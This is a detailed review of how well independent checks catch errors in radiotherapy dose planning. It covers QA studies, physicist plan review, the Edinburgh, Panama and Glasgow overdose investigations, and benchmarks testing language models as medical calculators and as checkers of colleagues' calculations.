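Kry, Glenn and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, tested whether a second calculation detects failures better than clinics' own measurements. They recalculated the doses for 339 phantom results collected since 2012, using each clinic's electronic plan, a commercial program called Mobius3D and IROC's own reference beam data. They found that, under the usual clinical criteria, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive as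 the clinics' measurements at detecting failures. Neither method was good at finding modest errors, where the phantom passed but the result was poor.

Even if recalculation is twelve times as sensitive as measurement, it may still miss many errors. Zhu and colleagues cite recent studies in which clinics' measurements had a sensitivity of only 5%. If that was the rate here, recalculation would have caught about 60% of failures.

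Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT Quality Assurance* (2021) argues that the comparison was unfair to measurement. The company sells some of the detector arrays that did badly, but some of its points are reasonable. A clinic's measurement could count as a pass if a single point came within 3% of the planned dose, and the main comparison pooled good measuring methods with poor ones. Stricter criteria would probably have caught more errors. But Kry and colleagues also compared the methods across a range of thresholds, and recalculation still outperformed the arrays.

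Sun Nuclear's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a second calculation cannot detect a machine that delivers the wrong amount of radiation or a plan that is corrupted on its way to the machine. Kry and colleagues acknowledge that recalculation tests only the calculation. The company cites a study in which measurements taken during treatment revealed 17 serious errors, four of them in file transfer. One plan was corrupted without any error message, and staff noticed only after the first session. This is another reason to verify transferred values.

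It did not test the clinics' inputs either, because IROC took the geometry and machine settings from each clinic's own files. By this report's definitions, IROC recalculated from the same inputs, with different beam data and a different program. The recalculation is therefore a strong check on beam data, where separate entry is useless, but a weak check on what people typed. The table shows what each check could be expected to catch, based on how the checks work rather than on test results. The margin in the third row is the extra tissue that doctors treat around a tumour in case the tumour moves.

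| Fault | Second program reads the plan's files | Second person enters the inputs from the source record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam data in the planning system | Yes, if its own beam data are separate and the effect is large | No |
| 66 gray entered when the prescription says 60 | No | Yes |
| Margin of 3 mm entered instead of 6 mm | No | Yes |
| Plan based on the wrong CT scan | No | Only if the second person selects the scan again |
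| Wrong dose in the signed prescription | No | No |
| Plan corrupted on its way to the machine | No | No |

### Planted faults and tighter limits

Researchers can also test a check by deliberately putting errors in plans. Wegener, Abu Rashed and Razinskas, in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation and phantom QA*, altered 30 head-and-neck plans so that at least one important dose was off by more than 2%. For example, they changed tissue densities or gave the planning system the wrong beam energy. A third of the errors went undetected by both a second calculation and a measurement in a phantom.

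The choice of action level made a large difference. When Wegener and colleagues picked the thresholds that best separated faulty plans from sound ones, one method alone missed four errors and the other missed nine, while the two together missed only one. The best limit for the second calculation was a difference of 1.5% in the dose to the target, or 2% when combined with the measurement, much tighter than the 5% many clinics reported in 2012. These results somewhat overstate how well the checks perform, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same plans.

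A tight limit is practical only if the second program is accurate enough not to raise constant false alarms. Hoffmann (2025), in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient-specific quality assurance*, used 100 plans to compare the check program Mobius3D, which relies on a faster approximate method, with one that simulates the paths of individual particles. The simulation program allowed much stricter limits, according to PTW, which sells it. *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy* reports that more than 95% of the points compared in its clinical plans agreed to within 3% or 3 mm. This suggests the program would raise few false alarms, but agreement on sound plans can't show how many faulty ones it would catch.

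Enthusiasm for calculation over measurement has still grown. *A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA*, a review from December 2025, found that every study it covered was favourable to Mobius3D. Some of those studies rated Mobius3D as comparable to a detector array at detecting errors, a more modest result than the twelvefold advantage in the phantom study.

### What physicists miss when they review a plan

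Besides the second calculation, a physicist normally reviews the whole plan before treatment and might notice a wrong input. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of near misses at one institution, limited to those that could have caused severe harm. Of 356 that arose before the physicist's review, they judged that the review had caught or could have caught 180. Only 125 of those 180 reached the review, and physicists caught 47 of the 125 (38%).

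The true rate could be higher or lower. Staff may not report errors that a routine review catches, which would make reviewers look worse than they are. Errors that nobody noticed are also missing, which would make reviewers look better than they are.

Checking the plan against the prescription had caught, or could have caught, 12 of the 180 events, and 13 of 66 in an international database. So even a perfect second entry of the prescription would have caught only 7% to 20% of the errors that the review could detect.

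A later simulation found a higher detection rate and showed which errors were hard to find. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) put 17 kinds of error into six mock patient charts and gave the charts to eight physicists. The physicists caught 67% of the errors (confidence interval 58% to 75%).

| Planted error | Detection rate (95% confidence interval) |
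|---|---|
| Planned dose differs from prescribed dose | 92% (67% to 99%) |
| Centre of treatment placed wrongly in the planning system | 38% (18% to 64%) |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% (0% to 39%) |

Separate entry can improve little on an attentive reader's 92%, at least for the prescribed dose. Both numbers are in the chart, and the physicist knows to compare them. By contrast, a plan based on the wrong scan can be entirely self-consistent. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a similar failure, in which none of the physicists noticed that slices were missing from a CT scan. In the same tests, one radiation therapist identified every problem with the scans aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans.

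Departments use several checks so that one may catch an error another misses. *Quality control quantification* estimates that a physicist's plan review could detect 63% of incidents and that seven kinds of check together could detect 97%. These figures assume that people do the checks well. Physicists in the 2016 study caught only 38% of the detectable errors that reached them, so 97% is probably too optimistic for everyday practice.

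### Wrong inputs to AI-made plans

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, September 2026) reports the test that comes closest to addressing wrong inputs. It used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI-based system for clinics in poorer countries. A user enters the prescription, the parts of the body to treat and the margins, and someone with a radiation oncologist's access approves the form. The system then outlines the organs and produces the plan, so data entry is almost the only thing a person can get wrong.

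The researchers made plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five of them. Five physicists reviewed the plans in a standard planning system. They had the written rules for prescriptions and margins but did not see the entry form, because the researchers assumed a busy reviewer might not look at it.

The physicists usually caught a prescription of 66 gray where the rules called for 60, and they never objected to a correct prescription. Court and colleagues report a detection rate of 80%. However, their list of plans shows only two such errors. Four of the five physicists caught the first and three caught the second, which would be a rate of 70%.

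The rules called for margins of 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm in every other direction, but four plans used 3 mm all round. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also objected to 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. On average they wrongly objected to about two-thirds of the correct plans, so their warnings are not much use to a clinic. The errors mattered because, with the correct margins drawn around the same targets, the dose that 98% of the prostate volume should receive came to 56.2 gray, below the required 57.

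The physicists struggled to check the margin because a finished plan shows it as a shape rather than a number. Two measured it by hand on the screen, which is difficult in three dimensions. The third recreated it in a different planning system, but planning systems draw the same margin slightly differently, so correct plans looked wrong. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the label of the outlined area did not help, nor did a reference outline.

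Separate data entry would avoid the measurement. A second person would read the rules and enter 4 mm and 6 mm, and a program would compare those numbers with the 3 mm on the original form. The mismatch would be as obvious as one between 60 and 66. Court and colleagues did not test separate entry, and it would not help if both people misunderstood the rules.

They favour changes to data entry instead. Each clinic would have default margins, and the system would warn anyone who changed them. Defaults would prevent many typing errors without a second person, though a wrong default would affect every patient whose plan used it. They also suggest checklists, which have some support. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, physicists and trainees found more errors in automatically generated plans when they used a checklist, and a much shorter version worked about as well as the original.

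The test was small, with five physicists from one institution, and used only prostate plans. A quarter of the plans contained a wrong input, far more than reviewers normally see, so physicists might be less alert in routine work than they were in the test.

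## What radiotherapy accident investigations found

Accident investigations start with a patient who got the wrong dose and work back through each person and program that could have prevented it. They show what checkers do in much more detail than tests with planted errors, which measure how many errors a check catches. The most useful case for judging separate data entry comes from Edinburgh, where two people did almost exactly what the method requires and both got the same wrong answer.

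### Edinburgh: the same mistake at two desks

In September 2015, a patient with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had radiotherapy at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre for pain from a collapsed bone in the neck. The oncologist prescribed 20 gray in five daily sessions, with half the dose from each side, but the patient received 40 gray. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*, published in 2016, describes what each member of staff did and identifies them only by letters.

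The centre's staff worked out simple treatments like this one by hand. The treatment point lay 5.5 cm below the skin, where 82.6% of the surface dose remains. Because two beams reach the same point, the written procedure was to double that percentage and divide the whole prescription by it:

2,000 ÷ (2 × 0.826) = 1,211 centigray at the skin on each side.

The machine delivered 0.983 centigray per monitor unit, so each side needed 1,232 monitor units, or 246 in each of the five sessions. Radiographer A forgot to double the percentage and got 493 per session.

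Radiographer B did the second calculation. Both radiographers said that B took the figures from the prescription sheet separately, sat at a different desk and compared answers with A only when both had finished. The Scottish Government's inspector found no reason to doubt this. B used the same method as A and similar tables. Like A, B forgot to double the percentage and got 493.

This separate, manual data entry failed even though neither person misread an input. The mistake was in the method and was easy to repeat. From 2012 to 2015, the centre planned 181 neck treatments, of which 121 used a single beam from behind, which needs no doubling, and only 53 used this two-beam arrangement. A remembered planning about five of the two-beam treatments in those four years, and B remembered between three and eight. Both thought the calculation was so simple that they didn't look at the written procedure.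 They agreed that they would have been less likely to make the mistake if the procedure had told them to split the dose between the beams.

The two calculations were less alike until autumn 2013, because the centre used its own programs for part of the calculating and checking. Then doubts arose about whether one of these programs suited the new treatment machines, and radiographers were told in a memo to do both calculations from the tables.

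### How the software came to agree

The centre's third check was a program called RadCalc, which computes the monitor units separately. Radiographer C correctly entered the prescription and the 493 into the planning system, and RadCalc imported them. RadCalc also required the dose that each beam should give to the centre of the neck in one session, 200 centigray. Its result had to agree with the manual one to within 2.5%, but the difference was much larger.

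| Calculation | Dose from each beam per session | Monitor units per beam |
|---|---|---|
| Correct manual calculation | 200 centigray | 246 |
| Radiographers A and B | 200 centigray intended, 400 in effect | 493 |
| RadCalc with the right dose | 200 centigray | about 244 |
| RadCalc after someone changed the dose | 400 centigray | 488 |

(The 244 is half of what RadCalc returned for twice the dose.)

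RadCalc had detected the error, but the radiographers found it confusing and trusted the manual calculation more because they found it easy. They also believed that RadCalc worked badly for this arrangement of beams. Radiographer A told the inspector that "it feels more like you have to make the RadCalc fit the calculation". Radiographer D tried to resolve the difference before a physicist took over, but nobody rechecked the manual calculation. At some point, someone changed the dose for each beam from 200 to 400. RadCalc then returned 488, and staff took the 1% difference as confirmation that 493 was right.

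The investigation never established who made the change. Radiographers C and D accepted that they might have altered some values but couldn't recall doing so, and the physicist was fairly certain that he had not. The inspector thought an ambiguous instruction was the most plausible explanation. The instruction, which the Scottish Government report reproduces, was to "enter the prescribed dose per fraction", meaning per session. The prescribed dose per session was 400 centigray, but the correct entry in the program was the 200 centigray from one beam. The centre had rewritten these instructions in February 2015 without retraining anyone.

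When the Scottish Government's inspector repeated the change, RadCalc also displayed a warning that the beams together exceeded the prescribed dose by 100%. The physicist said that this warning sometimes came up in treatments with more than one reference point, so it hadn't alarmed him. Another screen showed 200% where it should have shown 100%.

RadCalc was a good independent check until someone changed its inputs while the answer they hoped for, 493, was on the screen. Some students in Barchard and colleagues' experiment had cleared mismatches in much the same way. A safeguard would be for a new person to rerun the program from the prescription sheet without seeing the 493. Even that might have failed in Edinburgh, because if the ambiguous instruction was the cause, the new person could have misread it too, typed 400 and got a match at the first attempt.

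The radiographers who gave the treatment might have noticed that 493 was unusually high. They said they had probably been concentrating on the difficulty of positioning the patient. Staff discovered the error 11 days after the last session.

### A different operator, method and data set

The inspector assessed the centre against *Towards safer radiotherapy*, British guidance from 2007 that the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine helped to produce. It says that a different operator should check each calculation, preferably with a different method and a separate data set. In Edinburgh, different operators did the two manual calculations, but they used the same method and data set. The Scottish Government report recommends that the second calculation always use a different method. According to the report, the two calculations would have been highly unlikely to be wrong in the same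 way if the second had used both a different method and separate data.

That may be too confident, because it depends on the method. The guidance gives reverse checking as an example, in which the checker starts from the answer and works back to the prescription. For Edinburgh this gives

493 × 0.983 × 0.826 ≈ 400 centigray.

The prescribed dose is also 400 centigray per session, so a checker who forgot the second beam would miss the error. Counting both beams gives 800 centigray and reveals it. The method therefore has to make the second beam hard to overlook. The inspector's suggested worksheet does this by giving each beam its own column and starting each column with 1,000 centigray, half the prescribed total.

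Another recommendation is that staff must recheck the source data, how they entered it, and the manual calculation if the manual result and RadCalc's result disagree for no obvious reason. In Edinburgh, staff had checked only RadCalc, because they distrusted it.

The inspector also proposed comparing the monitor units with a list of usual values just before the first session. Such a list does not depend on the patient's inputs or the calculation method, so it can expose an error that everyone has repeated. This plausibility review does not rely on anyone's memory, but it would miss small errors.

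### Panama: several blocks traced as one

Between August 2000 and March 2001, Panama's national cancer institute irradiated 28 patients for about twice as long as it should have. A second person had checked the copying but not the calculation. At the government's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency sent experts, whose report is *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). By the time of their visit, eight of the patients had died, at least five of them probably because of the radiation.

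The institute's machine used a radioactive cobalt source, so staff set a treatment time instead of monitor units. Metal blocks shielded healthy tissue, and a physicist entered each block by tracing its outline on a tablet. The planning system accepted at most four blocks per beam, but one oncologist wanted dose maps for treatments with five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000, they found they could trace all the blocks as a single shape, going once around the inner edges and once around the outer ones.

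If the user traced both loops in the same direction, the program calculated about half the true dose at a depth of 10 cm and so roughly doubled the treatment time, which was essentially correct if the loops ran in opposite directions. The program gave no warning in either case, and its drawing of the blocks looked right.

A second physicist checked and signed each patient's chart. This check covered the transfer of figures from the prescription and the printout to the chart, but everyone assumed the computed time was correct. In November 2000, doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists went through the charts, found nothing wrong, and did not identify the problem until March 2001.

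A second person who traced the blocks again in the same way would have got the same doubled time. But the physicists had never written the new method down, and for some patients the loops did run in opposite directions. If the second person had happened to trace that way, one time would have been about twice the other. Suppose there was only a one in ten chance of this for each patient. Over 28 patients, the chance of at least one such mismatch would be

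1 − 0.9²⁸ ≈ 95%.

People have habits, so the real chance was probably lower, and the patients treated before the first mismatch would still have received the overdose. But the example shows that written procedures, while they prevent many errors, also make two people more likely to enter data in the same wrong way.

Entering the blocks one at a time, as staff still did for other parts of the body, was a more reliable check. This was possible for many of the affected patients because the physicists used the shortcut even with only four blocks.

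The IAEA asked for manual calculation because it bypasses both the program and the tracing. Take one of the 28 patients. The front beam was on for 1.32 minutes at 1.75 gray a minute, and 51% of the dose remained at the depth of the tumour. With small corrections for beam size and for the tray that held the blocks, this gives

1.32 × 1.75 × 0.51 × 1.05 × 0.982 ≈ 1.21 gray.

The other three beams brought the total to 3.82 gray a day, which a physicist could have compared with the prescription in a few minutes. The calculation does not need the outlines of the blocks, because the IAEA's tests showed that blocks in the corners of a beam barely change the dose along its centre.

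An early notice, the IAEA's *Radiological Emergency in Panama* (2001), lists the lack of a manual check when the method of data entry changed as one of the causes. The full report calls for a manual check for every patient before the first treatment. Checking every patient is safer, because staff may not think of a shortcut as a change that needs testing. In February 2001, while the overdoses were still occurring, outside auditors who had not been told about the new method tested the planning system with a single block and found its doses accurate to within 2.1%.

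### Glasgow: the right number on the wrong scale

In January 2006, a 15-year-old girl with a brain tumour received 58% more radiation than intended at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow. *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?* (Epstein, 2010) reconstructs the case from the official report. Until May 2005, planners typed doses into the planning system on a standard scale, so its printout gave the monitor units needed for 100 centigray. Staff then scaled that figure up to each session's dose. After a software upgrade, the system imported the actual dose, here 175 centigray, and the printout gave the monitor units for that full dose.

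A planner copied the new figure, which had already been scaled up, onto a form that still called for monitor units per 100 centigray, so it was scaled up a second time. According to Science 2.0's unsigned summary, *Glasgow radiotherapy accident, 2006*, the form listed 91 instead of 54, so each session used 1.75 × 91 = 159 monitor units instead of about 95.

Nobody noticed the error before Lisa Norris's radiotherapy began. PSNet's *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (2010), a short summary of the official report, lists ineffective double-checks among the causes, along with an inexperienced member of staff and gaps in supervision.

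Separate data entry could have caught the Glasgow error, but only if the second person had started from the prescription instead of the printout. The planner copied the number 91 accurately from the printout but gave it the wrong unit. A second person copying from the same printout would probably have written 91 too, unless they read the unit beside it. Someone who went back to the prescription and calculated the monitor units by hand would have got about 95 for each session, and comparing that with 159 would have exposed the error.

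Whether mistakes were noticed in the next two plans depended heavily on who looked at them. In the same month, a senior planner who had never planned this type of treatment saw that the plan and the form used different units, and corrected the figure. He did not know that the procedure had changed. In February, a radiographer asked why another plan was labelled "Rejected". A senior planner rechecked it to answer the question and discovered the earlier mistakes.

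The hospital had begun transferring data electronically partly because copying figures by hand causes errors. Epstein objects that fewer copying errors do not necessarily mean safer patients, because a wrong input then spreads automatically without anyone having to look at it. The accident supports this objection, but it does not show that copying by hand would be safer overall. It happened at the handover between an electronic system and a paper form, and transferring the data electronically all the way to the treatment machine might have prevented it.

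The Scottish Government compared the two Scottish accidents and blamed Glasgow's on a combination of failures in its quality system, and Edinburgh's on individual errors within a well-established one. That distinction matters for deciding who should fix the problems, but less for a second entry, because a confusing procedure can make a second entry fail even in a well-run department.

### How often the checks succeed

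Accident reports can't show how often a check works, because an error that someone catches seldom leads to an investigation. In Edinburgh, two radiographers made the same mistake on one of 53 similar treatments. No one knows how often one radiographer forgot to double the percentage and the other corrected it, because staff normally did the second calculation on a loose sheet of paper and threw it away at once. Software that stored both entries would show how often they disagreed and which was right.

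Epstein estimated a failure rate for Glasgow. He counted four failures in the five plans made after the upgrade, added 12 earlier treatments with no known failure, and concluded that the chance of such an incident was better than 25% each time. But staff planned those 12 treatments under the old procedure, and without them the same method gives about 71%. Five plans are too few to support either figure, though both are far too high for a hospital to accept.

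It is just as hard to judge a check by what happens after a hospital drops it. A French hospital overexposed 23 patients in 2004 and 2005 after dropping an independent check, but reported events did not change when the intensive care unit that Konwinski and colleagues studied dropped one. Hospitals that drop a check and have no accident are rarely investigated, so accident reports alone would make every abandoned check look essential.

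National reporting systems collect many more cases, including minor ones. The *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report*, which covers the United Kingdom in 2022 and 2023, estimates 5.7 reported errors per 1,000 attendances, or about 22,000 reports from about 3.9 million attendances. The rate was 5 per 1,000 in the previous two years. The most serious category, incidents that hospitals must report to a regulator, rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per 1,000 prescriptions. Fuller reporting could explain some of these increases. Serious harm is much rarer, and IPEM reports that from May 2000 to August 2006, about 3 in every 100,000 courses of radiotherapy in the UK involved an incident likely to have a significant effect on the patient.

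The *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report number 7* found that inaccurate data entry had made up a shrinking share of reported errors over five years, possibly because staff now copy less by hand. The number of data-entry errors may not have fallen, since the total number of reports can also change. Re-entering the inputs for a dose would not prevent the second most common type of serious incident in 2020 and 2021, which involved approving the images that staff take at the treatment machine. If typing errors are becoming rarer in radiotherapy, a second entry would catch fewer errors there than in a clinic where staff still type in a child's weight.

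## Tests of AI models as dose calculators and as checkers

A language model can now read a patient's notes, pick out the values a person would otherwise type into a dosing program, such as a child's weight, and calculate the result. It can also check a calculation that somebody else has done. Researchers have mostly tested these two tasks separately, so the models that checked calculations were usually given the input values and did not have to find them in the notes.

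### Where a model's calculation goes wrong

Many tests of AI models as calculators use MedCalc-Bench, a set of more than 1,000 test cases published in 2024. In each case, the model is given a patient note and must produce a result, such as an estimate of kidney function, that doctors would normally get from one of 55 medical calculators. The model has to choose the formula, find the inputs in the note, convert the units and do the arithmetic. The original scoring is based only on the final number, which may be up to 5% off.

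Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed 108 faulty cases and used another language model to mark each step separately. The score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of its acceptable answers had come from faulty steps, and the new marking also allowed less rounding.

They then counted the errors of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with and without two aids. One aid looked up the correct formula, and the other ran the arithmetic as a program.

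| Kind of error | Without aids | With both aids | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 170 | 78% |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 | 83% |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 83 | 59% |
| Missing input | 308 | 131 | 57% |
| Misjudged clinical meaning | 305 | 223 | 27% |
| Wrong input taken from the note | 301 | 237 | 21% |

Like dosing software for people, the aids removed most of the model's arithmetic and formula errors but left most of the wrong inputs. The counts are approximate because the marker agreed with human experts only about three-quarters of the time on which answers had a wrong input. Unit errors can be much larger for a model reading laboratory results than for a nurse reading a scale. A blood creatinine of 134 micromoles per litre is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so a model that reads it as 134 milligrams per decilitre overestimates it by a factor of nearly 90.

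Models have improved a good deal since the first trials, in which unaided ChatGPT got about a third of its answers wrong, according to *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026). *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) reported a score of 86.73% on 1,100 cases from a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, with GPT-5.5 writing a program for each calculator and a smaller model extracting the inputs. Working alone, the smaller model scored 69.46%.

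Of the 146 answers that were still wrong, 80 had at least one wrong input and 66 came from a fault in the program or in the form of its answer. About 97.5% of the inputs were right, but the calculators need six inputs on average, so if errors fell at random, 14% of cases would contain at least one. Wrong inputs led to wrong answers in only 7% of cases. Some wrong inputs probably didn't change the result, and some cases may have contained more than one.

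One of the 66 was a dose conversion. The task was to convert a patient's 162.935 mg of the steroid hydrocortisone to the equivalent dose of another steroid, dexamethasone. The smaller model extracted everything correctly. But the program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter word inside the longer one, and used the conversion for cortisone, a different drug. It returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.029 mg, about 19% too little. Zhong and colleagues had tried every program on eight earlier cases before using it, but those tests missed this fault. Separate data entry would not have exposed it either, because a second person using the same program would also have got 4.89 mg.

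### Finding the inputs in hospital records

In MedCalc-Bench, the model gets one note that contains the inputs it needs. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the search more realistic in *MedMCP-Calc*. They built a database from the records of 49,419 hospital patients, added partly synthetic records for 118 tasks, and worded the questions as vaguely as a busy clinician might. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, found 71% of the inputs it needed and got 34% of its calculations right. It also had to decide which calculators to use, so missing inputs explain only part of the low score.

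*PhysicianBench* (2026) tested models in a working record system. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks. Those tasks included placing orders and writing up plans, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model picks the wrong weight. Both tests predate the strongest current models.

In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) found with 2,268 cases that extracting the inputs becomes one of the main obstacles when a case needs several calculators. Their system therefore checks the inputs before it calculates. It checks that none are missing, that each is the right type of value, that each is among the permitted options, and that the units fit. Finally, it compares the inputs with the note, which is a read-through review rather than separate data entry. If a child's note says 24 lb and the model has extracted 24 kg, the error passes the first four checks, and only the comparison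 with the note could catch it.

### Wrong inputs in the answer key

MedCalc-Bench itself shows the risk of extracting inputs only once. GPT-4 extracted the values from each note, and scripts used them to calculate the official answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 test answers in two ways, one resembling a read-through review and the other resembling separate data entry.

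In the first check, five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each case's note, GPT-4's inputs and the official answer, and checked for mistakes. At least four copies flagged 279 answers (26.6%), which were counted as likely errors. In the second check, five copies received only the note and the question and calculated the result themselves. Their agreed result differed from the official answer by more than 5% in 220 cases, and in another 66 they agreed that the note could not answer the question. These cases make up 27.3% of the test. The copies reached no agreement on a further 160 cases, so the true share of wrong answers may be higher.

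In one case GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible albumin level. A second extraction can catch that kind of mistake, but not a faulty script, such as one that counted part of a coma score twice. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), a separate audit, documents more than 20 errors in the official calculator code.

Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most, usually without seeing either answer. The new answer matched the physician's in 37 cases and the old one in 10. The new answers were much better, but accepting them automatically would have been a mistake because 13 did not match the physician's. The result also doesn't show how much Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited from working blind, because it was a newer model than GPT-4 and could search the web and run code.

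The wrong answers harmed both the testing and the training of models. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower when Ye and colleagues marked them against the original answers instead of the new ones. A small model trained on the original answers agreed with the physicians in 38.4% of the 50 cases, compared with 51.9% for an identical model trained on the new ones. An error in an answer key affects everyone who relies on it, as wrong beam data does in radiotherapy.

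### Calculating when the inputs are supplied

In *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a program generates each question and computes the correct answer from the formula, so the test doesn't rely on extracted answers. The questions cover ten kinds of calculation that medical physicists do, including the monitor units for a radiotherapy beam. Of the 1,200 items, 600 require the model to calculate something and 600 require it to check a colleague's calculation. Ten models took the full test, and the two most expensive models took half of it. None of the models had a calculator or other tools.

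Four models answered 99.3% to 100% of the calculations correctly, with nine answers marked wrong in total. Nusrat found that four of the nine followed the official guidance on radiation shielding where the test question departed from it or left something open. The other five were real errors, including three misplaced decimal points that made a dose ten times too large or too small. A second calculation would almost certainly expose an error of that size, so even the most accurate models benefit from a check.

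### A worksheet or only the result

The checking items came in two formats. In a worksheet check, the model received the inputs and every step of the colleague's calculation, as in a read-through review. In a result check, it received the inputs and only the colleague's final number. The result check is closer to recalculation from the same inputs, though the model had the colleague's answer from the start, as in a primed check. Half of the calculations were correct, and each of the others contained one planted error.

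| Model | Calculations correct | Worksheet: errors caught | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: errors caught | Result only: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
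| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 98.7% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 94.7% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 94.7% | 42.0% | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 83.3% | 4.7% | 96.7% | 24.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96.0% | 67.3% | 90.0% | 84.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82.0% | 5.3% | 96.0% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69.3% | 60.7% | 95.3% | 71.3% |

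Five models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors in both formats, with false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, has a low calculation score mainly because its provider's filter blocked some answers and others broke off early; 98.5% of the answers it completed were correct. The five models' detection rates are far above the 77.7% for pairs of nurses in the 2026 simulation trial, and a check by GPT-6.1 Sol cost less than half a US cent. But the nurses also had to look after patients and inspect physical medicines, while the models were given all the numbers on a page of text.

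Many of the planted errors were also easy to notice, since more than half changed the result by over 20%. A rule that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range would have caught 37% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct results.

Six of the seven weaker checkers raised more false alarms when they were given only the result. A possible explanation is that a model with no steps to follow has to produce its own answer, and if that answer is wrong, it will object to a correct one. Nusrat tested this by calculating how often each weaker model would object if it simply compared the colleague's result with its own earlier answer to the same question. The calculated rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 13.3%, close to the observed 10.7%, and the calculated rates for four of the other six models were also close to those observed.

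### Why most alarms from a weak checker would be false

Half of the test calculations were wrong, but in a clinic nearly all of them are right. Suppose 1% are wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checks the results of 10,000 calculations as well as it did in the test. It would catch about 99 of the 100 errors. It would also object to 10.7% of the 9,900 correct results, which is 1,056 false alarms. The share of its alarms that point to a real error is

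99 ÷ (99 + 1,056) ≈ 9%.

So about ten of every eleven alarms would be false, even though the model misses almost no errors. In the earlier example, where two people each make errors in 1% of calculations, about half of the mismatches are false alarms. The share is much higher here because the model makes errors ten times as often as the person it is checking. For gpt-oss-120b, 96% of alarms would be false.

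Claude Sonnet 5.5 also suggested a corrected value with each of its 16 false alarms in the test, and all 16 values were wrong. It gave the right correction for 83% of the planted errors. A clinic that automatically adopted its values would therefore correct about 83 doses in 10,000 and introduce errors into 1,056.

With Claude Opus 5.5, 20% of the alarms would be real. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, which suggests that all of its alarms would be real, but 150 results are too few to be sure. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, in which case only 28% of its alarms would be real. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could see the steps on the worksheet, its false-alarm rate fell to 2%, and a third of its alarms would be real.

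### One missing correction

After the main test, Nusrat looked more closely at one error. Radiation from a treatment machine weakens with the square of the distance from its source. In these questions, the machine's output applied at a point slightly more than 100 cm from the source, while the tumour was at exactly 100 cm. If the first distance is 101.5 cm, the tumour receives

(101.5 ÷ 100)² ≈ 1.03

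times the stated output, so the beam needs about 3% fewer monitor units. Without this correction, the monitor units in the 20 cases came out 3.0% to 6.5% too high.

Six models did each of the 20 calculations themselves and also checked a colleague's version, sometimes with the correction and sometimes without it. All figures in the table are out of 20. The last column gives the number of wrong results that a program would have flagged by comparing them with the models' own answers. It was inferred from those answers, not tested.

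| Model | Own answer correct | Wrong worksheets caught | Wrong results caught | Correct results flagged | Wrong results a comparison would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 16 |

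Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the correction out of all 20 of its own calculations. It then accepted all 20 wrong results, because they agreed with its method, and objected to 19 of the 20 correct ones. In some answers it said that this kind of treatment needs no distance correction, which is true of machines whose output is specified at the tumour's distance. The two Edinburgh radiographers failed in the same way when they both forgot the second beam.

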